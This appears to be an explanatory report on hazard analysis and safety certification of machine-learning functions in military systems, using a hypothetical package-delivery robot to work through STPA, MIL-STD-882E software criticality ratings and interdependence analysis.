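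In the second new column, the evaluator records whether the function needs ML. If the developer is using approximations, the evaluator asks whether engineers could build a conventional algorithm from them. If the developer is using a sample, the evaluator asks whether engineers could divide the population into groups that written rules could handle. These questions are relevant to the planner, where one classifier weighs 17 attributes to choose among five statistical models, because an expert might be able to write those rules by hand. For a deep network, Nagy and Sivapragasam also ask whether there is enough training data and whether the developer considered an older, simpler method.

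Nobody is likely to write good rules for recognising a person from pixels, but the robot's task is only to identify the recipient, who could instead carry a coded radio tag or enter a one-time password. Both methods have weaknesses (a thief can steal a tag, for example), but an evaluator can analyse them by conventional means. Nagy and Miller's version of the example has a control screen on which the user can switch recognition from ML to a traditional method, so they evidently thought an alternative was possible.

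In the third column, the programme must justify letting the function act alone and document how a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check its output, or why none of them can. If there will be no check, Nagy and Sivapragasam want a record of the algorithm's weaknesses, its expected success rate, details of its training data and any outside review. An evaluator should ask for all this early, because once contractors have built the robot around a camera and a neural network, the programme is unlikely to replace them with a radio tag.

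### Failure categories and root causes

The extra columns identify the learned functions but give little information about how they might fail. To describe those failures, Nagy and Miller offer NOSSA three categories. In the first, the system produces a poor recommendation, perhaps because of biased training data. The second covers problems between people and the machine, such as operators distrusting the system, relying on it too much, misunderstanding it or introducing errors of their own. The third is attack, in which an enemy corrupts the system, jams it, steals information from it or takes it over.

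Behind these categories are 31 root causes, which Nagy and Miller take from a 2021 conference presentation by B. W. Johnson. They fall into eight groups:

| Group | Causes | How one of them might affect the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7 | Somebody labels photographs of the recipient's brother as the recipient |
| Data validation | 4 | Reviewers check the images for sharpness but not for correct labels |
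| Algorithm | 4 | The network overfits to computer-generated backgrounds |
| Data in operation | 3 | Rain on the lens corrupts the images |
| Operational complexity | 2 | Events move too fast for the operator and robot to decide together |
| Operator trust | 4 | The operator can't see why the robot chose someone |
| Operator error | 3 | The operator, watching two robots, misses a wrong match |
| Attack | 4 | A thief disguises himself as the recipient |

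Fifteen of the causes arise during development, and an evaluator can investigate them only with the training records and access described earlier. Nine concern operators or the pace and complexity of their decisions, so a tester who examined only the model would miss more than a quarter of the causes.

Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by "at least 15 functions" of a weapon to get at least 465 possible failure combinations for NOSSA to assess. Their table of weapon functions, which runs from transport and storage to navigation, target identification and detonation, appears to list only 13, which would give 403 combinations. "At least 15" may include functions they did not print, but neither total is a reliable measure of the work NOSSA faces.

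Many of the 403 combinations can't occur. Mislabelled training data can't affect a bunker with no ML component, and Nagy and Miller assume that storage and maintenance in the robot example involve no ML. They name navigation, target recognition and avoidance as functions that ML vision could support. If a weapon used ML only for those three functions, there would be 93 combinations. The total also depends on how finely the causes are divided. The list has separate entries for biased, incomplete and unrepresentative training data, which overlap a good deal. Merging those three would reduce the total from 403 to 377 but wouldn't make any weapon safer.

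The multiplication also leaves out accidents with more than one cause. Pairs of the 31 causes would alone give 465 combinations for a single function. One of Nagy and Miller's own examples has several causes. A ship's maintenance team downloads new training data for a weapon over a connection that drops several times. The checksums that would reveal a damaged file are missing, so the crew thinks the download succeeded. Nobody then knows, or can check, how likely the weapon is to malfunction.

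A count like this can help an evaluator estimate the size of a checklist. At an hour each, 403 combinations would take one person about ten working weeks. Laying them out in a grid also makes it obvious if nobody has considered, say, how an attack might affect navigation. The count does not show which combinations are likely or severe, and filling every cell does not show that the analysis is complete.

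### Hazards that arise when nothing has failed

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to deal with accidents in which no component breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Programmers had designed the software to substitute another missile when the chosen one was badly placed. Because an antenna stood between the dummy and its target, the software fired a live missile instead. The accident happened even though the pilot followed instructions and the software worked as designed.

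STPA is a four-step method that treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, that give commands and receive feedback.

1. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "a person other than the recipient can take a package". "The network misidentifies someone" is only a possible cause of that state, and starting with it would draw attention away from other causes.
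2. They draw the control structure. In the robot example, the operator can cancel a delivery or take manual control, the recognition network signals that it has found the recipient, and the motion network moves the arms. Camera images go to the recognition network, and the robot's position and state go to the operator's screen.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
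4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why someone or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in exactly four ways. The table applies them to the recognition network's signal that it has found the recipient, after which the motion network releases the package.

| How the signal can be unsafe | Example |
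|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The recipient is present but the network sends no signal, so the robot waits in a crowd with a package that someone could steal |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The network signals that a stranger is the recipient |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The network correctly recognises the recipient from some distance away, and the robot releases the package while still walking through the crowd |
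| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The signal stays on after the recipient has stepped aside and a stranger has taken their place |

The last row applies only to a continuous signal. If the network sends a single message, the analysts would treat the message going out of date as a timing problem.

These four cases resemble the four failures in functional hazard analysis, and a good analyst could find some of the same problems with either method. STPA also requires the analyst to state the context, so "the network signals too early" becomes "the network signals while the robot is still in the crowd", which a tester can set up. This case is quite plausible in Nagy and Sivapragasam's design, because the robot slows down, unfastens the package and extends its arms once it recognises that it is about to reach the recipient. A thief could take the package at that moment even if the network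 were perfectly accurate.

In one possible loss scenario, the first robot arrives a minute before the second and hands over its package, and the recipient leaves. The second robot then arrives and scores everyone in view, and a bystander with a similar profile scores above the threshold. The network may still have met its accuracy requirement, which allows some errors, and the robot may have arrived within its permitted time. Nagy and Sivapragasam had already recognised the danger of a late arrival. An analyst tracing the feedback would also notice that the robots do not share their images, so the second robot needs some other way to learn that the recipient has received a package and may have gone.

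The analyst can turn this into a requirement that, after one robot makes its delivery, the other must keep its package locked until an operator confirms that the recipient is still there. A developer concerned only with the network's accuracy would be unlikely to think of this requirement. Testers can check it by delaying one robot and placing a lookalike at the delivery point.

An analyst should keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. STPA is a worst-case method and does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so it can produce a long list of scenarios that an evaluator still has to rank.

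### What the Army gained from STPA

The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which helps decide whether equipment is safe to release to soldiers, has tried STPA on a family of future aircraft and the drones they would launch. Mutuel, who works there, reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that drew on several disciplines. An interface is any connection through which people or equipment exchange commands or information, such as a link between the two robots in the earlier example.

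The office also valued having specialists in safety, software, cybersecurity and human factors work on one model at the same time. Its list of stakeholders includes commanders, aircrew, ground troops, flight instructors and noncombatants. Because noncombatants are on the list, analysts consider harm to civilians from the beginning. Analysts who looked only for broken components might never consider that a weapon in perfect working order could strike the wrong building.

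Mutuel describes the STPA project team as "foundational to success". The team needs a facilitator, experienced and trained key staff, and representatives of those who operate, maintain, engineer and teach the system. The organisers have to adjust who they invite to each step. This is demanding for offices that already struggle to find people who understand ML.

Mutuel cautions that existing hazard analyses may suit some AI systems poorly, because the military may use those systems in flexible and uncertain ways. STPA-type analyses offer "an avenue but not a complete solution". The command was still revising its software safety rules for AI, including how it judges severity, software control and the scrutiny required, and STPA had not replaced any of those decisions.

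The Army's experience is encouraging but weak evidence. Mutuel doesn't say how many interfaces were missing or compare the result with another method's. *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022) describes work by Bell, the aircraft manufacturer, on the Army's planned attack reconnaissance aircraft. It reports that combining STPA with MIL-STD-882E and civil aviation methods made hazard identification more complete. But Bell was assessing its own process, and the Army cancelled the programme in February 2024, so there will be no accident record to check the analysis against.

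Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found, plus others, at much lower cost. Their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations and includes no numbers to support the claim. The claim also predates most military use of ML, so it doesn't show how well STPA works for learned functions. Interest is still growing. In April 2026, SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a webcast on applying STPA to systems that incorporate AI (SEI, 2026).

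### Combining STPA with a list of root causes

An evaluator who checked only the 31 root causes would probably miss the package released too early, because none of those causes would be present. The list also has no obvious place for the missing message between the robots, or for the handover switch if its fixed limit turns out to be too loose for foggy weather. None of these three problems is a fault in the data, the algorithm or the operator.

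The list also has no entry that deals directly with drift, or change over time. A network that worked in July may fail in December if the recipient grows a beard or people start wearing winter coats. STPA should prompt an analyst to consider drift, because one of its standard questions is whether a controller's decision rules have become inadequate through changes or degradation.

An analyst using only STPA would soon identify "the network signals that a stranger is the recipient". The handbook's suggested explanations include a flawed algorithm and a wrong picture of the situation. Both are correct but don't help much, and an analyst who knows little about ML could easily stop there. The root-cause list gives the analyst more specific causes to investigate, such as wrong labels, missing rare cases or too much reliance on synthetic images.

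One of the 31 causes is a badly chosen cost function, the formula that measures errors during training. A developer might have penalised the network equally for missing the recipient and for accepting a stranger. The network would then have learned to treat a wasted trip as seriously as a catastrophic mishap, and a diagram of commands and feedback would not show this.

Older methods of hazard analysis have a similar gap. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2025), warned in a presentation that two standard industrial techniques fail to capture risks such as dependence on training data and drift. Its presenters proposed adapting these techniques, which industry already knows how to use, to cover AI.

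*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to connect the two kinds of analysis. Analysts draw the activities of a person and an AI system and mark each point where one passes information to the other. At each point, they ask how often the output is acceptable, whether the errors have a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. They also ask what effect small changes in the input have, how uncertainty is reported, and how well the system performs at the edge of the intended conditions. They then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

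Their worked example is a fictional AI assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, a busy controller may ignore them or follow them without understanding why. Larwood and colleagues have not tested the method on a real system, and they say their questions are not exhaustive. But the questions are specific enough to use on the robots. For example, the question about small changes might reveal that the recognition network switches between "recipient" and "stranger" from one camera image to the next as the light changes.

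An engineer could deal with this by requiring the network to give the same answer for two seconds before the robot releases the package. That would prevent a single bad image from causing a delivery but would delay every handover, and the recipient might leave before the second robot was ready. The analysts would then need to recheck the unsafe control actions that involve timing.

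## Rating how much control the software has and how much scrutiny it needs

Once analysts have listed a system's safety-significant functions, they decide how closely to examine the software behind each one. For hardware, they would combine the severity of a possible accident with its likelihood, which they can estimate from past failures, such as those of a hydraulic pump on earlier aircraft. New software has no failure history, so under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), analysts instead combine severity with how much control the software has over the hazard. The resulting rating sets the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo.

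### Severity and control

The standard has four severity categories. A possible accident, or mishap, belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
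| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

A parallel scale covers environmental damage. Only unintended harm counts, so a weapon that kills the enemy soldier it was aimed at has not caused a mishap. According to JS-SSA, analysts use the severity a mishap would have without any safeguards. In the robot example, a better lock on the package would not change the severity, but a less dangerous package could lower it.

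The software control categories run from the most control to the least:

1. **Autonomous.** The software controls hardware that could cause a mishap, and nothing and nobody else can safely detect a problem and intervene.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap.
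3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for safety-critical decisions. In either case, the system must also have redundant, independent mechanisms for dealing with each hazardous condition.
4. **Influential.** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
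5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies or carries safety-significant information.

The standard calls whoever or whatever can intervene a "control entity" but does not define the term. Nagy and Sivapragasam count a human operator as one.

Some of the wording is hard to apply to neural networks. The note on category 1 mentions complex functions with "interacting parallel processors", while the note on category 2 describes moderately complex functions with no parallel processing or few interfaces. Neural networks usually run on chips that do many calculations in parallel, so a strict reader could put almost any of them in category 1, regardless of what the operator can do. The drafters probably meant separate processors whose interactions are hard to predict, but a programme would be wise to agree on the interpretation with its certifier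 early.

### The matrix and the work it requires

Analysts look up the severity and the control category in a matrix, which gives the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
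| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a level of rigour, which is the set of tasks the programme must complete:

| Index | Analysis | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific tests |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the function has no safety impact | None |

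Only three of the twenty cells require code analysis: catastrophic hazards in categories 1 and 2, and critical hazards in category 1.

The Department of Defense's standard states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the one safety engineers use for risk. The software matrix leaves out how likely the software is to cause a mishap. An index of 1 means the function needs a lot of scrutiny, and even a well-designed function may keep that index for its whole life.

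### The code-analysis obstacle

In conventional software, analysts can trace a hazardous function to the code that performs it and look for ways it could go wrong. Testers may also apply a strict rule called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule-based launcher finder, they would start with an object that the program reports as a launcher, then change only its length, only its number of wheels or only its temperature, and confirm that each change stops the report.

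This test would be nearly worthless for the network that recognises the recipient. The network's arithmetic contains few decisions of this kind, so a handful of images might satisfy the rule. Testers would learn that the arithmetic runs, but not whether the network can tell the recipient from a stranger with a similar profile. They couldn't try every possible input either, because even an image of 32 by 32 black or white pixels has more than 10^308 possible versions. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the index 1 tasks for a learned function would probably be impossible.

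The standard defines software as instructions together with the data that enable a computer to do its job. The term therefore covers the network's parameters as well as the code that does the arithmetic, so analysts who review only the code have not reviewed all the software.

The same difficulty affects index 2, which still requires design analysis. The design documents for a conventional program explain how it reaches a decision. For the recogniser, they would give the size of each layer, the training method and the score that counts as a match, none of which explains why a particular stranger scores too high. Nagy and Sivapragasam list among NOSSA's open questions what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. Moving a function from index 1 to index 2 therefore removes code analysis, which analysts can't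 usefully do, but leaves design analysis, which they may not be able to do well.

Incomplete analysis doesn't automatically stop a programme. If the index 1 tasks are unfinished, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, and the users' representative must agree before anyone accepts the risk. If the index 2 tasks are unfinished, the programme must record the risk as serious, and the users' representative must also agree before anyone accepts it.

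With a learned function, spending more money may not finish the work, and the remaining options are to accept the risk or redesign. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders suggests that acceptance might go badly, because the programme manager is under pressure to meet the military requirement and accepts the risk, while the warfighter assumes that the system is safe.

### Three designs for recognising the recipient

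Nagy and Miller prefer redesign because they expect human involvement to remove the need for a code check. Their slides, *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, equate autonomous AI functions with critical functions that have "no human monitoring or intervention". This suggests that any monitoring would be enough to avoid the check.

The matrix is stricter. Suppose the robots' developer considers three designs, with a wrong delivery counting as catastrophic in each:

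| Design | What happens when the network reports a match | Control category | Index | Code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | The robot hands over the package | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Veto | The robot hands over the package unless an operator stops it at once | 2 at best | 1 | Yes |
| Approval with safeguards | The package stays locked until an operator releases it and independent safeguards agree | 3 | 2 | No |

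The robot acting alone is a clear case. The network's report leads directly to the handover, and nobody can intervene.

The veto design resembles two kinds of software in Category 2. One kind controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The other displays information that calls for immediate action by the operator, and a fault or delay in the software would allow the mishap. In the veto design, the network controls the handover and the operator has to react to what appears on the screen.

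Even category 2 may understate the software's control. Suppose the robot takes four seconds to unfasten the package and extend its arms, and the operator needs six seconds to compare the person on the screen with a photograph. The operator can't prevent the handover, so the function belongs in category 1. The standard's note on displays is also oddly worded. It includes the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, which literally means that the operator never has time to spare, though the drafters may have meant the reverse. Under either reading, the index for a catastrophic hazard is still 1.

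The developer would have difficulty justifying category 3 for the veto design. The standard requires a control entity to complete the command, but in the veto design the command goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The developer could instead describe the network as a source of information for the operator's decision. Category 3 would then require several independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and one operator watching a screen does not meet that requirement.

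Nagy and Miller's claim therefore fails for the veto design, which may be the one they had in mind. Their entry for recognising the recipient describes a "human on the loop" who checks the identity "as seen by the robot". "On the loop" usually describes someone who supervises a machine that will carry on unless stopped. Their control screen lets the user verify the recipient visually, but they don't specify whether the robot waits for that verification. An evaluator would have to ask, because the answer could change the rating.

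The approval design can reach category 3 only if the system also has redundant sources of safety information and independent mechanisms that can respond in time. An operator who sees only the robot's camera image is not an independent source, since rain on the lens would mislead both the operator and the network. A reader that checks a coded radio tag carried by the recipient would add a separate source. The safeguards must also cover each hazardous condition, including a stranger stepping in front of the recipient after the operator approves the delivery. The lock could deal with this by checking the tag again just before it opens.

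The network does not qualify for category 4 ("influential"), although a developer might argue for that rating because the operator makes the final decision. Category 4 would reduce the index to 3 and remove the design analysis, but it covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses for marginal and negligible consequences. Nagy and Sivapragasam likewise treat category 3 as the safest category available to software that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information where a failure could be catastrophic.

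Nagy and Miller's claim is more accurate for less severe hazards. If the worst result of a wrong delivery were a permanent partial disability, the hazard would be critical, so the veto design would have an index of 2 and need no code analysis. If the worst result were a few lost working days, even the robot acting alone would have an index of only 3. Changing the package could therefore help as much as adding an operator, but the developer would have to lower the severity by two categories for the robot to act alone without code analysis. The package's value might prevent this, because a loss of $10 million is catastrophic even if nobody gets hurt.

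### What a lower rating is worth

The main objection to lowering the rating is that it reduces the paperwork without showing that the model errs less often. Suppose the network wrongly accepts a stranger in one of every hundred deliveries, and the developer adds an approval step. About one delivery in a thousand goes to the wrong person if the operator notices nine out of ten of these errors, but one in two hundred does if the operator notices only half. The control category depends on how the system is arranged, so both systems could have the same rating even though one makes five times as many wrong deliveries.

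A defender of the rating can reply that it is meant to measure the software's control over the hazard, not the model's error rate, and that the approval design does reduce that control. When the network accepts a stranger, the package stays locked unless the operator and the tag reader also fail. It then makes sense to examine the network less and the safeguards more. This loses very little useful evidence, because code analysis would have revealed so little about the network.

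The reply holds if the safeguards would work when the network is wrong. The operator needs enough time, some information that does not come from the network, and a real ability to reject a match, which evaluators have to test with people. The safeguards also need scrutiny. If software controls the lock, it is a safety-significant function with its own index. If that index is 1, analysts can at least read conventional code, so the redesign has moved the most important decision out of software they can't analyse.

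The reply is much weaker if the same conditions defeat both the network and its safeguards. Suppose the network makes a wrong match in 1% of deliveries and the operator catches 99% of ordinary wrong matches. If all of the network's errors were ordinary, about one delivery in ten thousand would go wrong. But if half of its errors involved lookalikes who always fooled the operator too, about one in two hundred would go wrong, or fifty times as many. Evaluators could not detect this problem from the model's accuracy and the operator's average performance alone, so they would have to find out which errors the operator misses.

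The standard has an optional appendix that partly addresses this. After the required analysis, evaluators can use it to rate a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two, and low with three. A wrong match would therefore be a serious risk in the veto design and a medium one in the approval design, assuming the operator and the tag reader are independent. This is a useful check on the original rating, but it counts a tired operator and a sturdy mechanical lock as one barrier each. It is also unclear whether an occasional wrong match is a "defect" if the network meets its accuracy requirement.

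The rating applies to the whole arrangement, including the operator's role, so a small change can invalidate it. If a later version skips the operator's approval to save time, the recogniser could return to index 1 even though nobody has altered the network. The U.S. Army's *The Safe Advantage* describes a check that could catch this. When software changes, the developer's safety engineer checks whether the new or modified software has a control category, an index and a set of rigour tasks.

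### Rigour tasks written for machine learning

The other way past the obstacle is to leave the high rating in place and write tasks that produce useful evidence about a learned function. Nagy and Sivapragasam made an early attempt. Their example is the mission planner's 17-attribute classifier, for which they had 15,000 training samples. They list questions about what would happen if the data reaching it were corrupted:

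- Would the developer need to train the model on corrupted data as well?
- Would this require a more complex training set, or simply more examples?
- Would it affect which algorithm works best?
- Can the developer find or create enough corrupted examples, and do they resemble the corruption that will occur in use?

For the recipient recogniser, an analyst might ask what happens if the infrared sensor fails and only colour images arrive. If the developer never trained the network on colour images alone, its scores could be unreliable, and code analysis probably wouldn't show this. Nagy and Sivapragasam also ask whether the training data came from one source or several. If an infrared image was taken a moment after its matching colour image, the network could learn a pattern that won't exist on the real robot.

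Nagy later expanded this work for NOSSA. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks a programme carries out depends on the degree of confidence it needs.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which tried STPA, had also begun adapting its software safety policy, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, to AI by May 2024. According to Mutuel, the revision covers how engineers assess defects and decide whether to change software, and the criteria for severity, control and rigour. Some of the tasks could come from Mutuel's wider list of safety concerns, which includes whether the training covers dangerous situations, whether training and testing are independent, and what limits to place on pruning (shrinking a model by removing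 parts of it).

The command expected to review only AI systems whose decisions people can override. This makes the veto design, in which a system acts unless someone overrides it, especially relevant. Such a system may well be in category 2, where a catastrophic hazard still requires code analysis. If the command keeps the standard's matrix, it will need a workable substitute for that analysis. It isn't clear whether the command has finished the revision.

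Civil aviation is working on a similar problem. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a planned process standard for aircraft products that use AI, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. It could apply to the recipient recogniser but not to the network that synchronises the robots' arrival, because that network uses reinforcement learning.

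ML-specific tasks direct attention to things that commonly go wrong with models, but no one has yet shown that a model that passes them makes fewer dangerous errors. Some of Nagy and Sivapragasam's questions require only an explanation, and a developer can write a good one even when the data set is bad. A written answer alone would be less likely to satisfy a requirement that the recogniser's rate of wrong matches stay below a stated limit with the infrared sensor switched off.

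Programmes also can't replace code analysis with these tasks at will. The standard permits other matrices only with formal approval, and its optional appendix advises that they meet or exceed the original level of rigour. JS-SSA allows the buyer and developer to agree on tailored tasks, which may give them some room to define code analysis for a neural network. A sensible definition might include the training program, the parameter file and the software that prepares the images. For a catastrophic hazard, using both these tasks and the approval design would be safer than using only one.

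### The status of MIL-STD-882F and MIL-HDBK-516D

A single set of ML tasks for all the services would probably have to come from a new edition of the standard. The Air Force drafted one, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. According to Green, its cover letter called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

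The following month, defence officials decided to set up a joint working group on the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* in October that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing edition. The working group still had to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of one from outside government. If officials chose revision, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then plan a further edition, 882G. The existing edition was amended in September 2023, but the stated purpose was to support a plan for reducing civilian harm.

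MIL-STD-882F does not appear to have come out yet. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, an entry in an online catalogue of military standards, lists the 2012 edition as active and nothing later. The catalogue could be out of date, since it also omits the 2023 amendment. But the Air Force safety supplement of May 2026 cites the 2012 edition too. For now, evaluators have to work with a matrix written before the military made much use of neural networks.

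Aircraft programmes also use MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of criteria for certifying that an aircraft is safe to fly. The government published a new edition, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026 after three years of work with industry. lesliehenry1's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, describes a new layout in which each criterion includes a standard and a method of compliance, which separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations. The notice doesn't mention machine learning, so it isn't evidence that the handbook has new criteria for learned functions. A programme that plans to use a learned function in flight should check the handbook itself and ask the airworthiness authority what evidence it will accept.

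## Building the interdependence analysis table

Interdependence analysis comes from robotics, where designers use it to work out how a robot and its operator can help each other. They fill in a table with a row for each ability that a mission requires. Nagy and Miller used the analysis to look for places where a person could catch a learned function's mistakes, and in their slides they call the idea of using it for weapon safety "out of left field".

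### Where the method comes from

Interdependence analysis is the main tool of coactive design, an approach to building robots that work closely with people. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) set out the approach in reaction to the usual practice of dividing a job into tasks and giving each task to a person or a machine. Some designers had made this division flexible, so that a robot's level of automation could rise or fall during a mission. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked on such systems for years, found it hard to decide what to adjust and when, and to predict what else a change would affect.

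They also object that assigning tasks ignores how the people and machines performing them coordinate. In the robot delivery example, a designer could assign recognising the recipient to the robot (a high level of automation) or to the operator (a low one). Either choice leaves open how the operator will learn that the robot has found someone and whether the operator will be able to see that person's face.

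Johnson and colleagues start from capacity, which means the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do something competently alone. A person or robot that lacks part of this capacity depends on help. The dependency is hard if the task is impossible without help, as when a robot needs someone to open a gate it can't open itself. It is soft if help would only improve the result. For example, a robot that can walk in the rain may still benefit from a warning that it has started to rain.

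Getting help often creates further dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an operator who helps the robot recognise people needs a camera image, so the robot depends on a radio link. Designers then have to decide what the robot should do if the link fails.

Coactive design has three requirements for partners who depend on each other:

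- Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the situation. The operator might see the robot's position and the face it is looking at.
- Predictability means that each partner can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. The operator might know that the robot always stops for ten seconds before a handover.
- Directability means that each partner can influence what the other does, through anything from a direct order to a warning. The operator might cancel the handover.

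All three apply in both directions. For example, the robot may need a sign that the operator is busy with the other robot. Johnson and colleagues aim for only enough of each quality to support the chosen relationship, since too much information can also cause problems.

### Filling in the table

The analysts need to know the mission, the surroundings and what each member of the team can do. They then work through six steps:

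1. Break the mission into tasks and subtasks.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and give each capacity its own row.
3. Name a performer for each row and colour-code how well it can do the job.
4. Name everyone and everything that could support the performer, and colour-code what their support could add.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a different performer, if there is one.
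6. Choose which kinds of support to provide, and write down what each partner must be able to see, anticipate and change.

The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do the task, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
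| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Provides help without which the task is impossible |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Can't help, so the performer has to work alone |

A red supporter is harmless next to a green performer but worrying next to a yellow one, because nobody can catch the performer's mistakes.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with an earlier robot, built by T. W. Fong, that could steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive over one. In the row for that judgment, the robot is yellow, and so is a person who could judge the obstacle from a picture. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask before it proceeds (predictability), and the answer has to change what the robot does (directability). Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture and a yes-or-no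 question.

Fong's robot decided for itself if nobody answered its question in time. This may be reasonable when the question is about rocks, but a robot carrying a hazardous package under the same rule would hand it over whenever the operator was slow to respond. The table entry should therefore state what happens when no answer comes.

Once designers choose a way to provide support, they check whether it has changed any other row of the table. Johnson's team learned the value of this in a virtual disaster-response contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. One task required a simulated humanoid robot to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful attempt and had the robot replay it automatically, but this often failed. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the automatic replay had removed the operator's chance to check it. The team first let the operator step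 through the recording, and eventually change, repeat or skip any step. Eight of the 50 recordings used in the hose runs still failed, but the team recovered every time.

The team won the contest with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but the teams also differed in skill and software, so the result doesn't show how much the table contributed.

### Looking for alternative paths and single points of failure

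A path is any combination of a performer and supporters that could do the job. Analysts read along a row to count the paths and see what would happen if one failed.

In the hose task, both the robot and the operator could position the robot's hand, but neither was fully reliable, so the team kept both options. It also gave the operator two ways to move the arm. The operator used an on-screen model of the arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled the joints directly for the rest. Three of the five hose runs would have failed without those direct commands, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a path just because operators seldom use it.

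A row with only one workable path is a single point of failure. The contest delayed communications by at least half a second, which is too long for a remote operator to help a walking robot keep its balance. The robot had to balance by itself, so the team worked hard to make its walking reliable. A safety evaluator who finds such a row could ask for strong evidence that the performer is reliable or for a redesign that adds another path. Nagy and Miller warn that some of these rows may be "showstoppers" for the Navy's certifiers.

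Counting paths can give false reassurance, because two paths that share equipment, such as the robot's camera, can fail together. The standard table has no column for shared equipment, so the evaluator has to trace what each path relies on before counting it as separate.

### A version for safety evaluators

Designers use the table to decide what to build, but safety evaluators usually receive a system that is already designed. Nagy and Miller therefore changed the table in three ways.

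First, they added a column for the component that performs each capacity. A robot may use motors and stabilisers to walk, and a computer vision module to recognise the recipient. If the component uses ML, the evaluator knows to examine it more closely.

Second, they attached three questions to each ML row, which correspond to their categories of failure. Could the algorithm produce a poor recommendation? Could something go wrong between the operator and the machine? Could an enemy be interfering? At this stage the evaluator only has to find out whether a person could intervene to prevent each problem, not resolve the questions.

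Third, they propose another column for suspected root causes and the reason for each suspicion. An entry might read "lack of rare examples, because the developer had no photographs of the recipient in a hood". An evaluator could turn this directly into a request for data or a test.

Nagy and Miller also simplify the method. An ordinary analysis would compare at least two arrangements, one in which the robot performs and the person supports, and one in which they swap roles. They consider only the first, because in their example the robot always makes the delivery. This is reasonable for walking through the streets, but it could hide useful alternatives for individual rows. For instance, the operator could perform the recognition while the network only points out likely matches.

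Most of the support in the example goes through a control screen with seven functions:

1. Take manual control of direction, speed and obstacle avoidance.
2. See what the robot is doing and change who should receive the package.
3. Cancel the delivery.
4. Check the recipient visually.
5. Abort the operation.
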